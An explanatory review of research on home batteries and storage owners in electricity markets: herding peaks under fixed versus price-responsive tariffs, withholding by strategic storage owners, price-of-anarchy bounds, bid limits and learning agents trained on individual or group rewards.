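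Payments between neighbours cancel out, so the group bill is what the homes pay the grid plus battery wear. Using one more kWh costs the neighbourhood 7.3 cents when it has a surplus and 33.3 cents when it has a shortage, and under truthful bidding the auction sets the same prices. Homes that correctly anticipated these prices would therefore keep the group bill low without coordination, just as price-takers in a wholesale market minimise the generation cost. The loss when every home copies the schedule occurs because the homes act on a price gap that their own actions have removed.

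At the simulator's prices, storing a surplus kWh gives up 7.3 cents of export income and later replaces 0.85 kWh of grid electricity, worth 28.3 cents. After about 2.6 cents of battery wear, the neighbourhood saves roughly 18 cents. If the kWh comes from the grid at 33.3 cents, the same cycle loses almost 8 cents. The loss is larger if so many batteries discharge in the evening that the neighbourhood has to export the energy at 7.3 cents.

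### Separate networks and a shared network

Pan and colleagues then replaced the fixed schedule with independent learning, using two versions each of two standard algorithms, PPO and SAC. In one version, every home had its own neural network. In the other, called parameter sharing, all 1,200 homes used a single network as their policy. The network received each home's own observations, so two homes could still act differently if one had a fuller battery or a larger solar surplus.

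With parameter sharing, each home's reward is still its own profit, but every update to the shared network changes the behaviour of all the homes at once.

Homes with separate networks charged their batteries during the solar surplus and discharged them in the evening, heavily under PPO and slightly under SAC. Homes with a shared network sold the energy already in their batteries and then kept them nearly empty. Pan and colleagues suggest that sharing a network makes it harder to learn outcomes in which only some homes store energy. The simultaneous updates may also contribute. If a shared network starts charging at midday, it does so in many homes, and the price gap may disappear before the network can learn to profit from it.

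The neighbourhood could still use its batteries well if every home behaved identically. All 1,200 homes charging at half a kilowatt would draw about 590 kilowatts in total, the same as 225 homes charging at the schedule's 2.62 kilowatts. The cost would also be the same, because losses and wear in this simulator are proportional to the energy stored. A shared network could in principle have learned to charge the batteries slowly.

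Learning lowered household costs compared with truthful bidding and idle batteries. The shared PPO network had the lowest average cost, cutting the daily cost per household from €1.20 to between €0.69 and €0.77 across three training runs. Separate PPO networks beat truthful bidding more consistently. All three of their training runs did so on each of the 64 test days, while all three runs of the shared network did so on 54 of those days.

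Almost all of the 43 to 52 cents saved by the homes with a shared network must have come from free energy in their batteries, so the lower average doesn't show that the network used the batteries better. Every test day began with the batteries half full, which gave each one 3.85 kWh above its minimum level. The homes neither paid for that energy nor had to replace it by the end of the day, and those with a shared network hardly recharged their batteries. A real household could make this saving only once. A change in bids alone can't reduce the average bill, because truthful bidding already matches every trade the neighbours can make.

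For this market, Pan and colleagues compare the learned policies with truthful bidding, untrained networks and the fixed schedule, but not with a single central planner. The results therefore don't show how much more such a planner could have saved. Pan and colleagues also warn against treating the learned policies as equilibrium strategies or as predictions of how real participants would behave.

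### The dispute over synchronised peaks

Batteries that respond to the same price can also strain the local grid. A neighbourhood's transformer must carry the highest combined load of its homes. This is normally well below the sum of their individual peaks, because households use the most power at different times. If all their batteries charge in the same cheap hour, which researchers call herding, the homes' peaks coincide. The resulting peak affects the cost of cables and transformers, which neither the group bill nor the generation cost includes as defined here.

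*Collective effects and synchronization of demand in real-time demand response* (Han, Witthaut and colleagues, 2022) showed how severe herding could be. Its simulated batteries did not learn. Each charged at full speed whenever the price was below a threshold, which was higher when the battery was emptier. The researchers generated the prices in advance, so charging did not affect them.

Random differences between homes averaged out without batteries, so total demand hardly varied, but adding batteries often pushed it close to zero or to its maximum. In one configuration, homes used 0.5 kilowatts on average and charged their batteries at 2 kilowatts, so the peak was about five times the average demand. The highest peaks tended to follow long expensive periods, which left the batteries empty, so they all began charging as soon as the price fell. Such a peak can therefore occur while the price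 is still fairly high and supply may be tight.

Most later simulations kept the assumption that charging does not affect the price. Hirth (2026), in *The overlooked price feedback*, reviewed 18 simulations of home batteries and found that none let wholesale prices respond to the batteries and almost all produced new peaks. Hirth argues that these studies overstate the problem, because a national fleet large enough to overload local transformers is also large enough to raise the price in the hours when it charges.

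To test this, Hirth simulated 100 German homes using weather and prices from 2025. Half had solar panels, and up to 50 had an 8 kWh battery that could charge at 4 kW. An optimiser minimised each home's own bill, with perfect knowledge of prices for the month ahead. In one version, prices were fixed regardless of what the batteries did. In the other, 190,000 identical neighbourhoods made up the national fleet, and the price rose with the cube of national demand minus wind, solar and battery output. Hirth then solved for prices and battery schedules that were consistent with each other. Even in this version, each home treated prices as given when planning its battery use.

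*Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks* (Hirth, 2026) applied the same method to electric cars. The table below compares the results when half the homes have a battery or a price-optimised car. The peak is the average import during the busiest 1 per cent of hours. The car figures adjust for the 18 per cent increase in electricity use that the cars cause.

| Measure | Fixed prices | Responding prices |
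|---|---|---|
| Change in import peak with home batteries | +83% | −6% |
| Correlation between two batteries' hourly operation | 0.88 | 0.54 |
| Hours a year with all batteries at full power in the same direction | 169 | 7 |
| Share of battery charging meant for resale to the grid | 44% | 20% |
| Change in import peak with electric cars | +260% | +5% |

Prices that respond to demand reduce the peak in two ways. Charging in the cheapest hour raises its price until neighbouring hours are equally attractive, which spreads charging over more of the night. The gap between cheap and expensive hours also shrinks, so buying electricity to resell is less profitable. Homes then use their batteries more to store their own solar power, and the best time to do that depends on each home's panels and habits. The correlation between batteries is still substantial, at 0.54, so they charge and discharge together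 much of the time.

### How homes would reach the equilibrium

Hirth's method finds a consistent set of prices and schedules, but it does not show how independently operated homes would reach it. Under an hourly tariff, the retailer announces tomorrow's prices before the batteries act. The retailer, or traders who spot the pattern, must therefore predict the batteries' response and include it in their day-ahead auction bids.

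Even with a perfect forecast, charging can jump back and forth between hours from day to day. In equilibrium, the price may be the same throughout the hours in which the batteries charge, so the owners have no reason to prefer any particular hour. If one hour is slightly cheaper, identical batteries will all choose it. Once retailers expect this, that hour becomes the most expensive and the batteries move to another. Hirth acknowledges this problem. The simulation avoids it by assuming that the homes follow the retailer's planned schedule.

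Differences between batteries and households can remove the ambiguity by giving each home a single best schedule. A contract that lets the retailer control the batteries directly also works, because the retailer can divide the charging among them. But that is central control, so its success wouldn't show that separately operated agents can coordinate through prices.

### When a local peak remains

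A short calculation explains why the two kinds of simulation disagree. Hirth (2026), in *An analytical model to explain under which conditions home batteries create new load peaks*, starts with a neighbourhood that uses L kilowatts during the cheapest hour of the night, apart from its batteries. If the price is fixed, all *n* batteries charge at their maximum power P, and the local peak is

L + nP.

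In the German example, L is 78 kilowatts and 50 batteries add 4 kilowatts each, for a total of 278 kilowatts. The neighbourhood's highest load without batteries was 169 kilowatts, so 23 batteries are enough to create a new peak.

If the price responds, the national fleet fills the dip in demand during the night. Suppose that national net demand falls in a straight line to its minimum and then rises again, changing by *r* gigawatts per hour on each side. The batteries charge until demand is level across the bottom of the dip, because only then is the price the same in all the hours they use. The energy they store forms a triangle. If its height is D gigawatts, its base lasts 2D/r hours and its area is D²/r gigawatt-hours. This area must equal E, the total energy that the fleet stores, so

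D = √(rE).

A neighbourhood that owns a share *s* of the national storage draws the same share of the charging power. Its peak is therefore

L + s√(rE).

On the most demanding night in the simulation, *r* was 3.9 gigawatts per hour and the fleet stored 76 gigawatt-hours, which gives a *D* of about 17.2 gigawatts, or 91 kilowatts for each of the 190,000 neighbourhoods. Other load that night was 68 kilowatts per neighbourhood, for a total of 159 kilowatts. The full simulation gave 163 kilowatts. Both totals are below the old peak of 169 kilowatts.

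This formula does not include the batteries' maximum power, because most batteries stay below it when charging is spread over several hours. The steepness of the price curve does not appear either, as long as the price always rises with demand. In the full simulation, doubling the batteries' power without changing their capacity left the winter-night charging peak unchanged. Halving or doubling the steepness of the price curve raised the peak by 10 to 13 per cent, so the formula is only approximate.

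The most important exception is a neighbourhood with more storage than average. If the national fleet stays the same size, about 57 batteries in a neighbourhood instead of 50 are enough to create a new local peak. If the batteries are concentrated in half as many neighbourhoods, the winter charging peak in each rises by about 42 per cent, which would bring the total in the German example to roughly 200 kilowatts. Larger batteries have a similar effect. On a day that is sunny nationally but cloudy in one neighbourhood, the 50 batteries there could draw up to 200 kilowatts at midday, when the neighbourhood has room for only about 110 kilowatts more.

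The first formula applies again when tariffs are set in advance. A time-of-use tariff has the same cheap hours every day, and its price does not rise when too many batteries charge. The same is true of a network fee that varies on a fixed timetable. In this model, such fees can create local peaks, although network operators often propose them as a remedy for those peaks.

### Evidence from real homes

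Most of the field evidence comes from tariffs of this kind. *Herding from Uncoordinated Smart Charging of EVs* (Samende, Akshaya and colleagues, 2025) followed 96 British households whose cars charged under time-of-use tariffs, typically with low prices from 23:30 to 05:30. A company scheduled each car's charging to reduce its owner's bill. The study then used the recorded charging data in simulations of two local networks, of 120 and 205 homes.

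A new peak formed at about one in the morning once 20 per cent of homes had a car. Above 30 per cent, it exceeded the evening peak. At its highest, it was 2.4 to 4 times the evening peak, depending on the network. The cars' locations made almost no difference, which suggests that timing caused the peak. The charging behaviour was real, but the overloaded networks were simulated, and the cars responded to a price timetable that they could not affect. The trial therefore confirms that cars charge at the same time under fixed prices, but it did not test how they would behave if prices responded to their charging.

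Samende and colleagues propose that network operators pay charging companies to spread their demand and keep it between 40 and 70 per cent of an allotted capacity. They describe how the payments would work but give no figures for how much the scheme would lower the peak.

Hirth's review of home batteries includes a British field experiment with 708 installations in low-income homes, where the tariff was cheapest from 2 to 5 a.m. Imports peaked at 2 a.m., about 40 per cent above the earlier evening peak. Five of the six field studies of cars that Hirth lists found a new peak, though one of them found it only under a time-of-use tariff. Only two of the six used hourly wholesale prices, and of these the Danish study found a new peak but the Dutch one did not.

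These trials cannot settle the dispute about large fleets because few countries have enough price-responsive cars to test it. Hirth also reports anecdotal evidence that retailers do not yet anticipate how these cars respond. For now, real hourly tariffs may therefore behave much like the fixed prices that Hirth criticises other researchers for assuming. The simulations with responding prices describe a market with a large fleet whose response retailers or traders have learned to predict.

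### Losses that remain when batteries don't move the price

Separately operated batteries can also waste energy without affecting the price. *Social Welfare in Battery Charging Games* (Krogmann, Lenzner and colleagues, August 2025) proves this with game theory rather than learning. In its model, prices may vary over time but do not respond to the agents, power lines have limited capacity, and batteries may charge only from surplus electricity. The paper measures how much of the available electricity reaches someone who needs it, not bills or generation costs.

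In one of their examples, a single battery can store one unit of energy. A surplus unit is available in periods 1 and 3, and someone needs a unit in periods 2 and 4. The battery is most useful if it stores and delivers a unit twice. But if the price rises every period, the owner earns more by buying in period 1 and selling in period 4, so only one unit reaches a consumer instead of two. With more periods of this kind, the owner's preferred plan still delivers one unit, while the best plan delivers one for every two periods.

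Another example has two homes and three periods. The first home has surplus electricity in period 1, the second needs it in period 3, and the line between them is open only in period 2. To use the surplus, the first home's battery must store it until period 2, and the second home's battery must then store it until period 3. Neither battery can help by acting alone, so leaving both idle is a Nash equilibrium, in which all the surplus goes to waste.

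The same construction works for longer chains. With T > 2 periods, Krogmann and colleagues show that the loss can be unlimited at any set of prices if at most T − 2 agents can change their plans together. If T − 1 agents can do so and prices rise over time, the best possible outcome delivers at most T times as much electricity as the equilibrium. These are worst cases in a deliberately simple model, not estimates of how much energy real neighbourhoods waste. But they show that correct prices may not be enough when a useful plan needs several batteries to act in sequence.

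### What an agent can learn from recorded prices

Recorded prices don't reflect the agents' combined response, so Pan and colleagues warn that profits calculated from them overstate what a strategy earns once many homes adopt it. In their neighbourhood, a calculation using prices from days with idle batteries would show each home earning the full €1.13 from the fixed schedule, even if all 1,200 homes were about to adopt it and lose money.

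Retraining on newer prices may not solve the problem. Prices from days when everyone charged at midday would show little or no profit in charging at that time. If every home learned from them, the batteries might all stop charging then, the price gap would reopen, and the next round of training would make the old schedule look profitable again. Hirth describes a faster version of this back-and-forth in retailers' forecasts.

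A simulator with responding prices avoids this mistake only if the other homes respond too. A single learning agent among 1,199 idle batteries would still find the €1.13 gain. To learn the effects of mass adoption, the agent has to train alongside roughly as many active batteries as will operate in the real market, and those batteries must also change their behaviour as they learn.

Of these studies, only the one by Pan and colleagues tests whether learning agents can cope with such a market, and in that study only the agents with separate networks kept using the batteries. The homes in Hirth's study optimise with perfect foresight, so their results describe what well-informed price-takers would do. Even a learning agent that matched them would have no reason to avoid a peak in a neighbourhood with unusually many batteries, because neither the wholesale price nor the agent's reward reflects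 the load on the local transformer.

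## Battery owners large enough to move the price

Unlike the owner of one home battery, a company that controls hundreds of megawatts of storage has good reason to allow for its effect on the price. The formula given earlier for a strategic buyer also applies to a seller. If the company sells q units in an hour at price p, another unit is worth

p + qp′

to it, where p′ is now negative because each extra unit sold lowers the price.

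Suppose the evening price is $100 per MWh, each extra MWh sold lowers it by 5 cents, and storing and delivering a MWh costs $60. An owner already selling 10 MWh would sell another, because it would gain $99.50 in revenue: the $100 price minus 5 cents on each of the 10 MWh. An owner already selling 800 MWh would gain only $60 and stops, although buyers would still pay almost $100. A price-taker would keep selling until the price fell to $60. Charging works the same way in reverse, because buying more raises the price of everything the owner is already buying. An owner that accounts for its effect on the price therefore charges less in cheap hours and sells less in expensive ones, which is called withholding.

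The 1,200 households that copied one schedule lost money because they overlooked how prices would respond. A battery owner who withholds capacity predicts the price response correctly and profits from it. This raises the generation cost above the minimum that price-takers would have reached.

### How large the loss can be

*The Welfare Gap of Strategic Storage* (Jiang, Nie and Skoulakis, 2026) illustrates the loss with demand that follows a sine wave over the day, 1 + sin(2πt). Net demand is demand minus the battery's output. The price is twice net demand, and the generation cost is net demand squared. Without a battery, the average generation cost is 1.5. A planner with an unlimited battery flattens net demand completely and lowers the average cost to 1, a saving of 0.5.

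An owner who removes a share k of the swing in demand earns k(1 − k), because a larger share means more sales but a smaller gap between the high and low prices. Profit is highest at k = 1/2, where the owner moves half as much energy as the planner and saves 0.375. That is three quarters of the planner's saving, because the first units moved replace the most expensive generation. The planner's battery earns nothing because it removes the price difference entirely.

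The planner's saving is 4/3 of the owner's. Jiang and colleagues call this ratio the price of anarchy, but it compares savings. The ratio of total costs is smaller, at 1.125 to 1.

They prove that 4/3 is the worst possible ratio for one owner whenever the price rises in a straight line. Demand may be random, and the battery may have limits on its power, capacity and speed of adjustment. To see why, let D be demand and B the battery's output at each moment, negative while it charges, and let ⟨X, Y⟩ be the average of X × Y over the day. The saving in generation cost is proportional to

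W(B) = 2⟨D, B⟩ − ⟨B, B⟩,

while the owner's profit is proportional to ⟨D, B⟩ − ⟨B, B⟩. Relative to the benefit of trading, the owner's objective puts twice as much weight on the penalty for large trades. The owner's best plan, Bₒ, cannot become more profitable by moving slightly towards an idle battery or towards the planner's plan, Bₚ. From these two conditions, Jiang and colleagues derive

4W(Bₒ) − 3W(Bₚ) ≥ 3 × the average of (2Bₒ − Bₚ)².

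An average of squares cannot be negative, so the planner's saving is at most 4/3 of the owner's. The ratio reaches 4/3 only if the planner trades twice as much as the owner at every moment, as in the sine-wave example. A tight limit on the battery's power brings the ratio closer to 1, because the owner and the planner then both run the battery at its limit for much of the day.

With n identical competing batteries, the worst ratio falls to (n + 1)²/(n(n + 2)). The table below applies this to the sine-wave example.

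| Number of owners | Share of the demand swing removed | Share of the planner's saving achieved | Owners' joint profit, relative to one owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| 2 | 67% | 89% | 89% |
| 3 | 75% | 94% | 75% |
| 4 | 80% | 96% | 64% |
| 12 | 92% | 99.4% | 28% |
| 48 | 98% | 99.96% | 8% |

Competition between battery owners lowers both the generation cost and the owners' profits. Hu, Ludkovski and Zhang (2026), in *Modeling Stochastic Multi-Agent Interaction in Intraday Battery Energy Storage Dispatch*, write that competing operators charge and discharge more than is socially optimal. In the sine-wave example, that is true only if the social optimum is defined as the operators' maximum joint profit. Two or more competing owners move more energy than a cartel would, but less than the amount that minimises the generation cost. If 48 owners merged, or trained their agents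 on a shared profit, their joint profit would rise about twelvefold and a quarter of the possible saving in generation cost would be lost. Coordinated training of these agents would therefore be harmful unless they were jointly rewarded for minimising the generation cost, which would leave the owners with no trading profit.

In Hu and colleagues' own simulation, eight operators of combined solar and battery plants reduced the daily gap between the highest and lowest price from $33 to less than $18. Unlike the table, this result does not isolate the effect of competition, because adding operators to the model also adds batteries.

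The 4/3 limit depends on the price rising in a straight line with demand. Jiang and colleagues construct a market where demand is 1 for half the day and 0 for the other half, and the price climbs very steeply as demand approaches 1. Extra sales in the busy half lower the price so fast that they add almost no revenue. In one version, where the price without a battery is 200 in the busy half and 2 in the quiet half, the owner shifts about 1 per cent of peak demand, while the planner shifts 50 per cent and saves three times as much. If the peak price is 2,000, the ratio is about 4.5, and it grows without limit as the curve gets steeper.

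The ratio is lower when the price rises more gently with demand. If the price is proportional to a fixed power of demand, the ratio is at most 2, and if it is proportional to the square of demand, the highest ratio is 27/19, or about 1.42. These results cover a single battery owner and a day with only two levels of demand.

Storage can still be much better than no storage, even when its owners withhold some of it. *Bidding strategies for energy storage operators in a 100% renewable electricity market* (Abate, Keles and colleagues, 2025) models western Denmark with only renewable generation, so storage is the main source of flexibility. In the model, each owner in turn chose its most profitable schedule until the schedules stopped changing. The batteries reduced both shortages and wasted renewable output compared with having no storage. When a few owners held most of the capacity, they withheld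 some of it, which raised prices and slowed the reduction in shortages and waste.

### Agents that learn to withhold

In these models, the owners know how the price responds. Eschenbaum and Greber tested whether trained agents would learn to withhold on a neighbourhood platform with six members. Three have batteries: a home with 8 kWh of storage, a home with 14 kWh, and a storage company with 10 kWh that neither generates nor consumes electricity. Two other homes have only solar panels, and the last has neither panels nor a battery.

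The price depends on r, the amount that members offer for sale divided by the amount that they want to buy. If r is above 1, all trades take place at the grid's export price of 5 cents per kWh. Otherwise, sellers receive

1.5/(0.25r + 0.05) cents per kWh,

and buyers pay a weighted average of this price and the grid's 30 cents. The selling price falls quickly, from 30 cents when members offer almost nothing to 15 cents when they cover a fifth of demand and 5 cents when they cover all of it.

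A small neural network controls each battery. It uses the battery's charge, the hour, the battery owner's demand and solar output, and a price signal to set how fast the battery charges or discharges. Because the batteries' actions and the price depend on each other, the simulator recalculates both up to six times for each simulated hour to make them consistent.

*Multi-Agent Deep Hedging* (Eschenbaum, Greber and Szehr, 2025) introduced the training method. After simulating whole days, the program works backwards through the calculation to find how each parameter in an owner's network affected that owner's bill. The battery's action changes the owner's net trade, which changes the platform's total supply or demand, then the price, and finally the bill. Price-taking mode, described earlier, blocks the link from the totals to the price.

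The average daily payment to the grid, a proxy for the community's resource cost, was $5.67 when a planner controlled all three batteries, $5.71 with price-taking agents and $6.07 with strategic agents. With strategic agents, evening buyers on the platform paid an average of 16 cents per kWh instead of 13.

Each figure is an average over five training runs with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a run's random events. The standard deviations were 67 cents for the planner, 58 for the price-takers and 45 for the strategic agents, all larger than the 36-cent gap between strategic agents and price-takers, so the averages alone are weak evidence. The spread of the difference is more informative, because runs that share a seed probably also share much of their random variation. When Eschenbaum and Greber repeated the comparison and reported that spread, strategic training added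 49 cents with a standard deviation of 18. Another repetition gave 53 cents. Strategic training therefore very probably raises the grid payment, by about 6 to 9 per cent, but the 4-cent gap between the planner and the price-takers could easily be chance.

The planner is also a trained network, so the cost it reaches may not be the true minimum. In the 2025 study, the learned planner did best in a community of four homes but did worse than the separately trained agents in one of around 60 homes, because it had too many combinations of actions to explore.

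Part of the measured loss may come from how the simulation ends each day. Strategic agents finish with more energy in their batteries, but the grid payment gives no credit for it, and each test day starts with empty batteries. A real owner could use that energy the next morning.

### Whether the agents have reached an equilibrium

In Eschenbaum and Greber's retraining test, two owners saved an extra 0.5 and 0.6 cents a day, and the third paid 0.2 cents more. These amounts are tiny compared with a household bill, but strategic training saved each owner only 0.5 to 3.2 cents a day in the repeated comparison. The agents are close to an equilibrium, though the test is less precise than the small amounts suggest. The third owner's loss also shows that retraining does not always find the best response.

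Price-taking agents cost the community less than strategic ones. Eschenbaum and colleagues compared trained agents with a simple rule that stores a home's own surplus for later use. In a community of four homes, the total cost was lower than under that rule by 6.1 per cent with the planner, 3.5 per cent with price-taking agents and 1.5 per cent with strategic agents. But price-takers are not in equilibrium, because an owner can gain at the others' expense by allowing for its own effect on the price. If every owner does so, much of the group's saving disappears.

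### Dividing the same storage among more owners

In another experiment, Eschenbaum and Greber divided a fixed 10 kWh of storage among one, two or three owners. The only other members were the two homes with solar panels and no battery. The withheld share in the table is the reduction in exports compared with price-taking agents.

| Owners | Daily grid payment, strategic | Daily grid payment, price-taking | Share of exports withheld | Highest combined charge |
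|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.77 | $2.02 | 71% | 1.9 kWh |
| 2 | $2.45 | $2.10 | 34% | 3.1 kWh |
| 3 | $2.30 | $2.28 | about 0% | 4.1 kWh |

A sole battery owner raised its daily profit from 4 cents to 12 by withholding capacity, while the two homes together paid 82 cents more. Of that increase, 75 cents went to the outside grid. Each kWh not stored sells for 5 cents at midday and costs 30 cents to replace in the evening, a loss of 25 cents, so the 75 cents corresponds to 3 kWh a day.

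The pricing rule explains why a sole owner withholds so much. Suppose the owner fills the battery for 5 cents per kWh during the midday surplus and has no storage losses. Price-takers would keep selling in the evening until the price fell to 5 cents, which happens when they cover all demand. The sole owner earns most by covering 29 per cent of demand, at a price of about 12 cents, and withholding the other 71 per cent. The simulation gave the same figure, but the exact match is partly coincidence because the calculation ignores capacity limits and changes in demand.

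Eschenbaum and Greber conclude that three owners remove most of the distortion. The strategic agents did improve, but part of the gap closed because the price-takers' grid payment rose from 2.02 dollars to 2.28. That payment should not depend on how many people own the same total storage. Three strategic owners still cost the community 14 per cent more than 2.02 dollars. The simplified calculation also suggests that some withholding should remain, at 44 per cent with two equal owners and 31 per cent with three. The result for three owners is uncertain because the withheld share varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points.

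Eschenbaum and Greber also tested communities made up of two and three copies of the original six-member community. The extra cost of strategic training fell from 9.3 per cent with six members to almost nothing with 12 and 18. That result comes from a single training run at each size.

### Changing the pricing rule

A platform can also reduce withholding by making its price less sensitive to each owner's sales. Eschenbaum and Greber compared their usual rule, based on the ratio of supply to demand, with two others. The mid-market rule sets a fixed price of 17.5 cents, halfway between the grid's two tariffs, for the smaller side of the market. The linear rule starts from 17.5 cents and lowers the price by 2.5 cents for each kWh of excess supply, or raises it by 2.5 cents for each kWh of excess demand. Under both rules, the larger side trades what it can on the platform and the rest at the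 grid's tariff.

The table gives the daily change in cents when agents train strategically instead of as price-takers.

| Pricing rule | Battery owners' bills | Other members' bills | Grid payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply–demand ratio | −5.5 | +39.3 | +49.1 |
| Mid-market | −0.9 | +0.7 | −1.1 |
| Linear | −8.3 | +8.4 | +4.2 |

The platform makes no profit under any of these rules, so the changes in bills should add up to the change in the grid payment. Under the ratio rule they add up to 34 cents, 15 cents less than the 49-cent change in the grid payment. If the bills credit owners for energy left in their batteries but the grid payment doesn't account for it, about 3 kWh of leftover energy would explain the difference. The true loss would then be smaller than 49 cents.

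Withholding disappears under the mid-market rule because, when demand exceeds supply, a seller receives 17.5 cents however much it sells, so p′ in the formula p + qp′ is zero. But the rule also removes the reason to store electricity for resale. The storage company pays 17.5 cents to charge at midday, when supply is plentiful, and receives 17.5 cents for the same energy in the evening. Its result was exactly the same in both training modes, as it would be if its battery stayed idle. Eschenbaum and Greber report only the difference between the two modes under each rule, so the table does not show which rule gives the lowest grid payment.

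Under the linear rule, almost all of what owners gain by withholding is a transfer from other members. Just before supply meets demand, sellers receive 17.5 cents per kWh, compared with about 5 under the ratio rule. An owner already selling 3 kWh would gain about 10 cents from selling one more kWh, which is more than the 5 cents the energy was worth at midday.

When agents could also see past buying and selling prices and average supply and demand, the daily grid payment fell from 5.69 to 5.64 dollars with price-taking agents but rose from 6.22 to 6.75 dollars with strategic ones. Eschenbaum and Greber suggest that better information helps strategic agents exploit their effect on the price, but they advise caution because results varied widely between runs. The share of exports withheld fell from 5.1 to 3.8 per cent, which does not fit their explanation well.

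Even with withholding, the platform benefits members who have no battery. The home without panels or storage would pay $1,585 a year if it bought only from the grid. On the platform, it pays $921 when the battery agents are price-takers and $971 when they are strategic.

### Forty-eight batteries under ten ownership structures

Brock and colleagues studied the same question in a wholesale market. They expanded a standard test grid from one battery to 48. Together, the batteries could supply 2.4 gigawatts and run at full power for three hours. The researchers divided them equally among 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12, 16, 24 or 48 owners. The batteries were the same in every case, so any difference in outcomes had to come from ownership.

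A fairly simple policy with 128 adjustable parameters sets each battery's charging rate based on the time of year, week and day, how far demand deviates from its usual pattern, and the battery's own charge. The researchers first trained a planner's policy to minimise fuel cost. They then gave each owner a copy and trained it further to maximise that owner's profit. The experiment therefore starts from the efficient outcome and measures how far self-interest moves the market away from it.

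With one owner, the batteries charged and discharged more slowly than under the planner, so prices varied more. Storage revenue was higher and fuel cost fell by less. As each owner's share fell, both measures moved towards the planner's results. Brock and colleagues show these results in a graph without stating the size of the loss, but the trend agrees with the sine-wave table.

Agents that learn at the same time may keep adjusting to one another without settling. Brock and colleagues prove that this does not happen when the cost function C(Q) is quadratic, because the market is then a potential game. In a potential game, when one agent alone changes its actions, a single function shared by all agents changes by the same amount as that agent's own objective.

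The reason is a symmetry between owners. If owner *i* buys qᵢ, its marginal cost is C′(Q) + qᵢC″(Q), where C′ is the price and C″ its slope. For one function to describe every owner's incentives, a purchase by owner *j* must change owner *i*'s marginal cost by as much as a purchase by *i* changes *j*'s. The two effects are

C″ + qᵢC‴ and C″ + qⱼC‴,

where C‴ is the rate at which the slope changes. Owners with different positions have equal effects on each other only if C‴ is zero. The price is then a straight line and the cost function is quadratic.

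The shared function is the generation cost plus the penalty on large individual positions described earlier. When all the owners take small steps to improve their own results, they lower this function, so they cannot cycle. Under mild conditions they settle at a point where no owner can gain from a small change. This stability does not make the result efficient. A sole owner also reaches a stable outcome, but with a higher generation cost than the planner's.

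A more realistic cost curve, in which the price rises sharply when the first fossil plant starts, does not in general give a potential game. Training still converged for all ten ownership structures, with almost the same results as under the quadratic curve. This is limited evidence that training converges in general, because all owners started with the same policy and received the same updates, so their policies remained identical. When qᵢ equals qⱼ throughout, the two effects above are equal for any smooth cost curve, and training again follows a single function. Training could still fail to converge for owners with different fleets or starting policies.

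Brock and colleagues also checked whether an owner could gain by making small changes to its trained policy. The results suggested an equilibrium when each owner held a large share of the fleet. The check was inconclusive for small shares, even with the quadratic cost curve, which suggests that the test was too noisy. The model leaves out congested power lines, which can give a modest fleet considerable influence over the local price.

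### Limits on storage bids

A market operator can try to restrict withholding without changing how owners train their agents. For a gas-fired plant, it can compare the owner's bid with the cost of fuel. This check is much harder for a battery, because the main cost of selling now is losing the chance to sell the same energy later at a higher price. An owner may bid high to raise the price or because it expects a shortage that evening.

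*Locational Energy Storage Bid Bounds for Facilitating Social Welfare Convergence* (Qi and Xu, 2025) proposes a limit on batteries' selling bids that accounts for this uncertainty. The market operator calculates the cheapest schedule for the coming hours, with enough spare supply to meet demand at a chosen probability, usually 95 per cent. This calculation gives the value of a stored unit of energy at each location. The limit is the cost of battery wear plus the highest such value, adjusted for storage losses, and the operator reduces any higher bid to that level. The limit falls as the battery fills, because each extra stored unit is worth less, and rises when demand is harder to predict.

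The limits were tested on a model of the New England grid with 76 fuel-burning generators. Storage power equalled 20 per cent of peak demand, and renewables equalled 30 per cent. When uncertainty was low, the limits reduced total system cost by an average of 0.17 per cent. The largest reduction in any reported case was 0.48 per cent, with more storage and the most extreme bids. When uncertainty was high, the average reduction with storage at 20 per cent of peak demand was only 0.06 per cent, because many high bids were then reasonable.

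In the case with the 0.17 per cent saving, the limits also raised storage profits by 10 per cent. An owner that profits from withholding should earn less when an operator stops it. The simulated owners based their bids on day-ahead prices and an assumed level of price uncertainty, so many of the bids that the limits reduced were too cautious, and the limits were mostly correcting mistakes. With storage at 35 per cent of peak demand, low uncertainty and moderate withholding, the limits did reduce profits, which is closer to what one would expect when owners benefit from keeping prices high.

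The operator also has to avoid making the limits too strict. When Qi and Xu lowered the required probability to 85 per cent under low uncertainty, storage profits fell by 14 per cent and the system cost fell by 0.20 per cent, hardly more than with looser limits. They recommend a probability between 90 and 95 per cent.

A limit on bids works only if owners state a price. In Brock and colleagues' model, owners tell the operator how much they will charge or discharge and accept whatever price results. They can withhold by scheduling less, and a cap on prices would not affect them.

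## Homes trained on their contribution to a shared cost

Coordinated training can change agents' objectives by rewarding each agent for its effect on the group's result, whereas a cap on bids only blocks some of the ways a battery owner can pursue an existing objective. A research group at the University of Oxford tested this kind of reward on simulated homes that schedule their heating, car charging and appliances.

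In *Scalable multi-agent reinforcement learning for distributed control of residential energy flexibility*, Charbonnier, Morstyn and McCulloch (2022) trained agents on the solutions of an optimiser. In *Centralised rehearsal of decentralised cooperation*, Charbonnier, Peng and colleagues (2023) replaced the optimiser with a neural network that estimates each home's effect on the group. Charbonnier's doctoral thesis, *Multi-agent reinforcement learning for the coordination of residential energy flexibility* (2023), compares the two methods in detail.

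### What the shared cost contains

Each simulated home has electric heating, solar panels, some appliances that can run later, and an electric car that can feed power back to the home or the grid. The simulator keeps rooms within set temperatures and cars charged for their trips, so the agents cannot save money by making anyone uncomfortable.

In the main experiments, the cost that the homes try to lower in each period is

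c(g + kg²) + export charge + battery wear.

Here g is the group's net import from the main grid, and c is the electricity price plus a carbon charge of £70 per tonne of carbon dioxide. The term kg² approximates the energy lost on the way from the main grid. The export charge is proportional to the energy that homes export, and battery wear is proportional to the energy that moves through their batteries. Each car battery must end the day at the charge it started with, so that using up its starting charge doesn't count as a saving.

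The price changes through the day but does not respond to demand. Charbonnier explicitly neglects the homes' effect on it. Every cost term except the losses is a sum of costs that each home causes by itself, so only the losses link one home's cost to another's. The losses grow with the square of g, so they work like a price that rises very slightly with the group's demand.

The shared cost is therefore the group's bill plus carbon and losses, with market prices that the homes cannot affect. That assumption is fair for 30 homes, but it means the experiments cannot show whether coordinated training would deal with the price effect.

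### Own bill, group total or contribution

An agent in such a group could train on its own bill, on the group's total result, or on a contribution reward. If G is the group's result, such as the group bill with a minus sign, agent *i*'s contribution reward is

Dᵢ = G(all actions) − G(the same actions, with *i*'s default action instead).

In the Oxford work, a home's default is to charge the car as soon as it is plugged in and to delay nothing.

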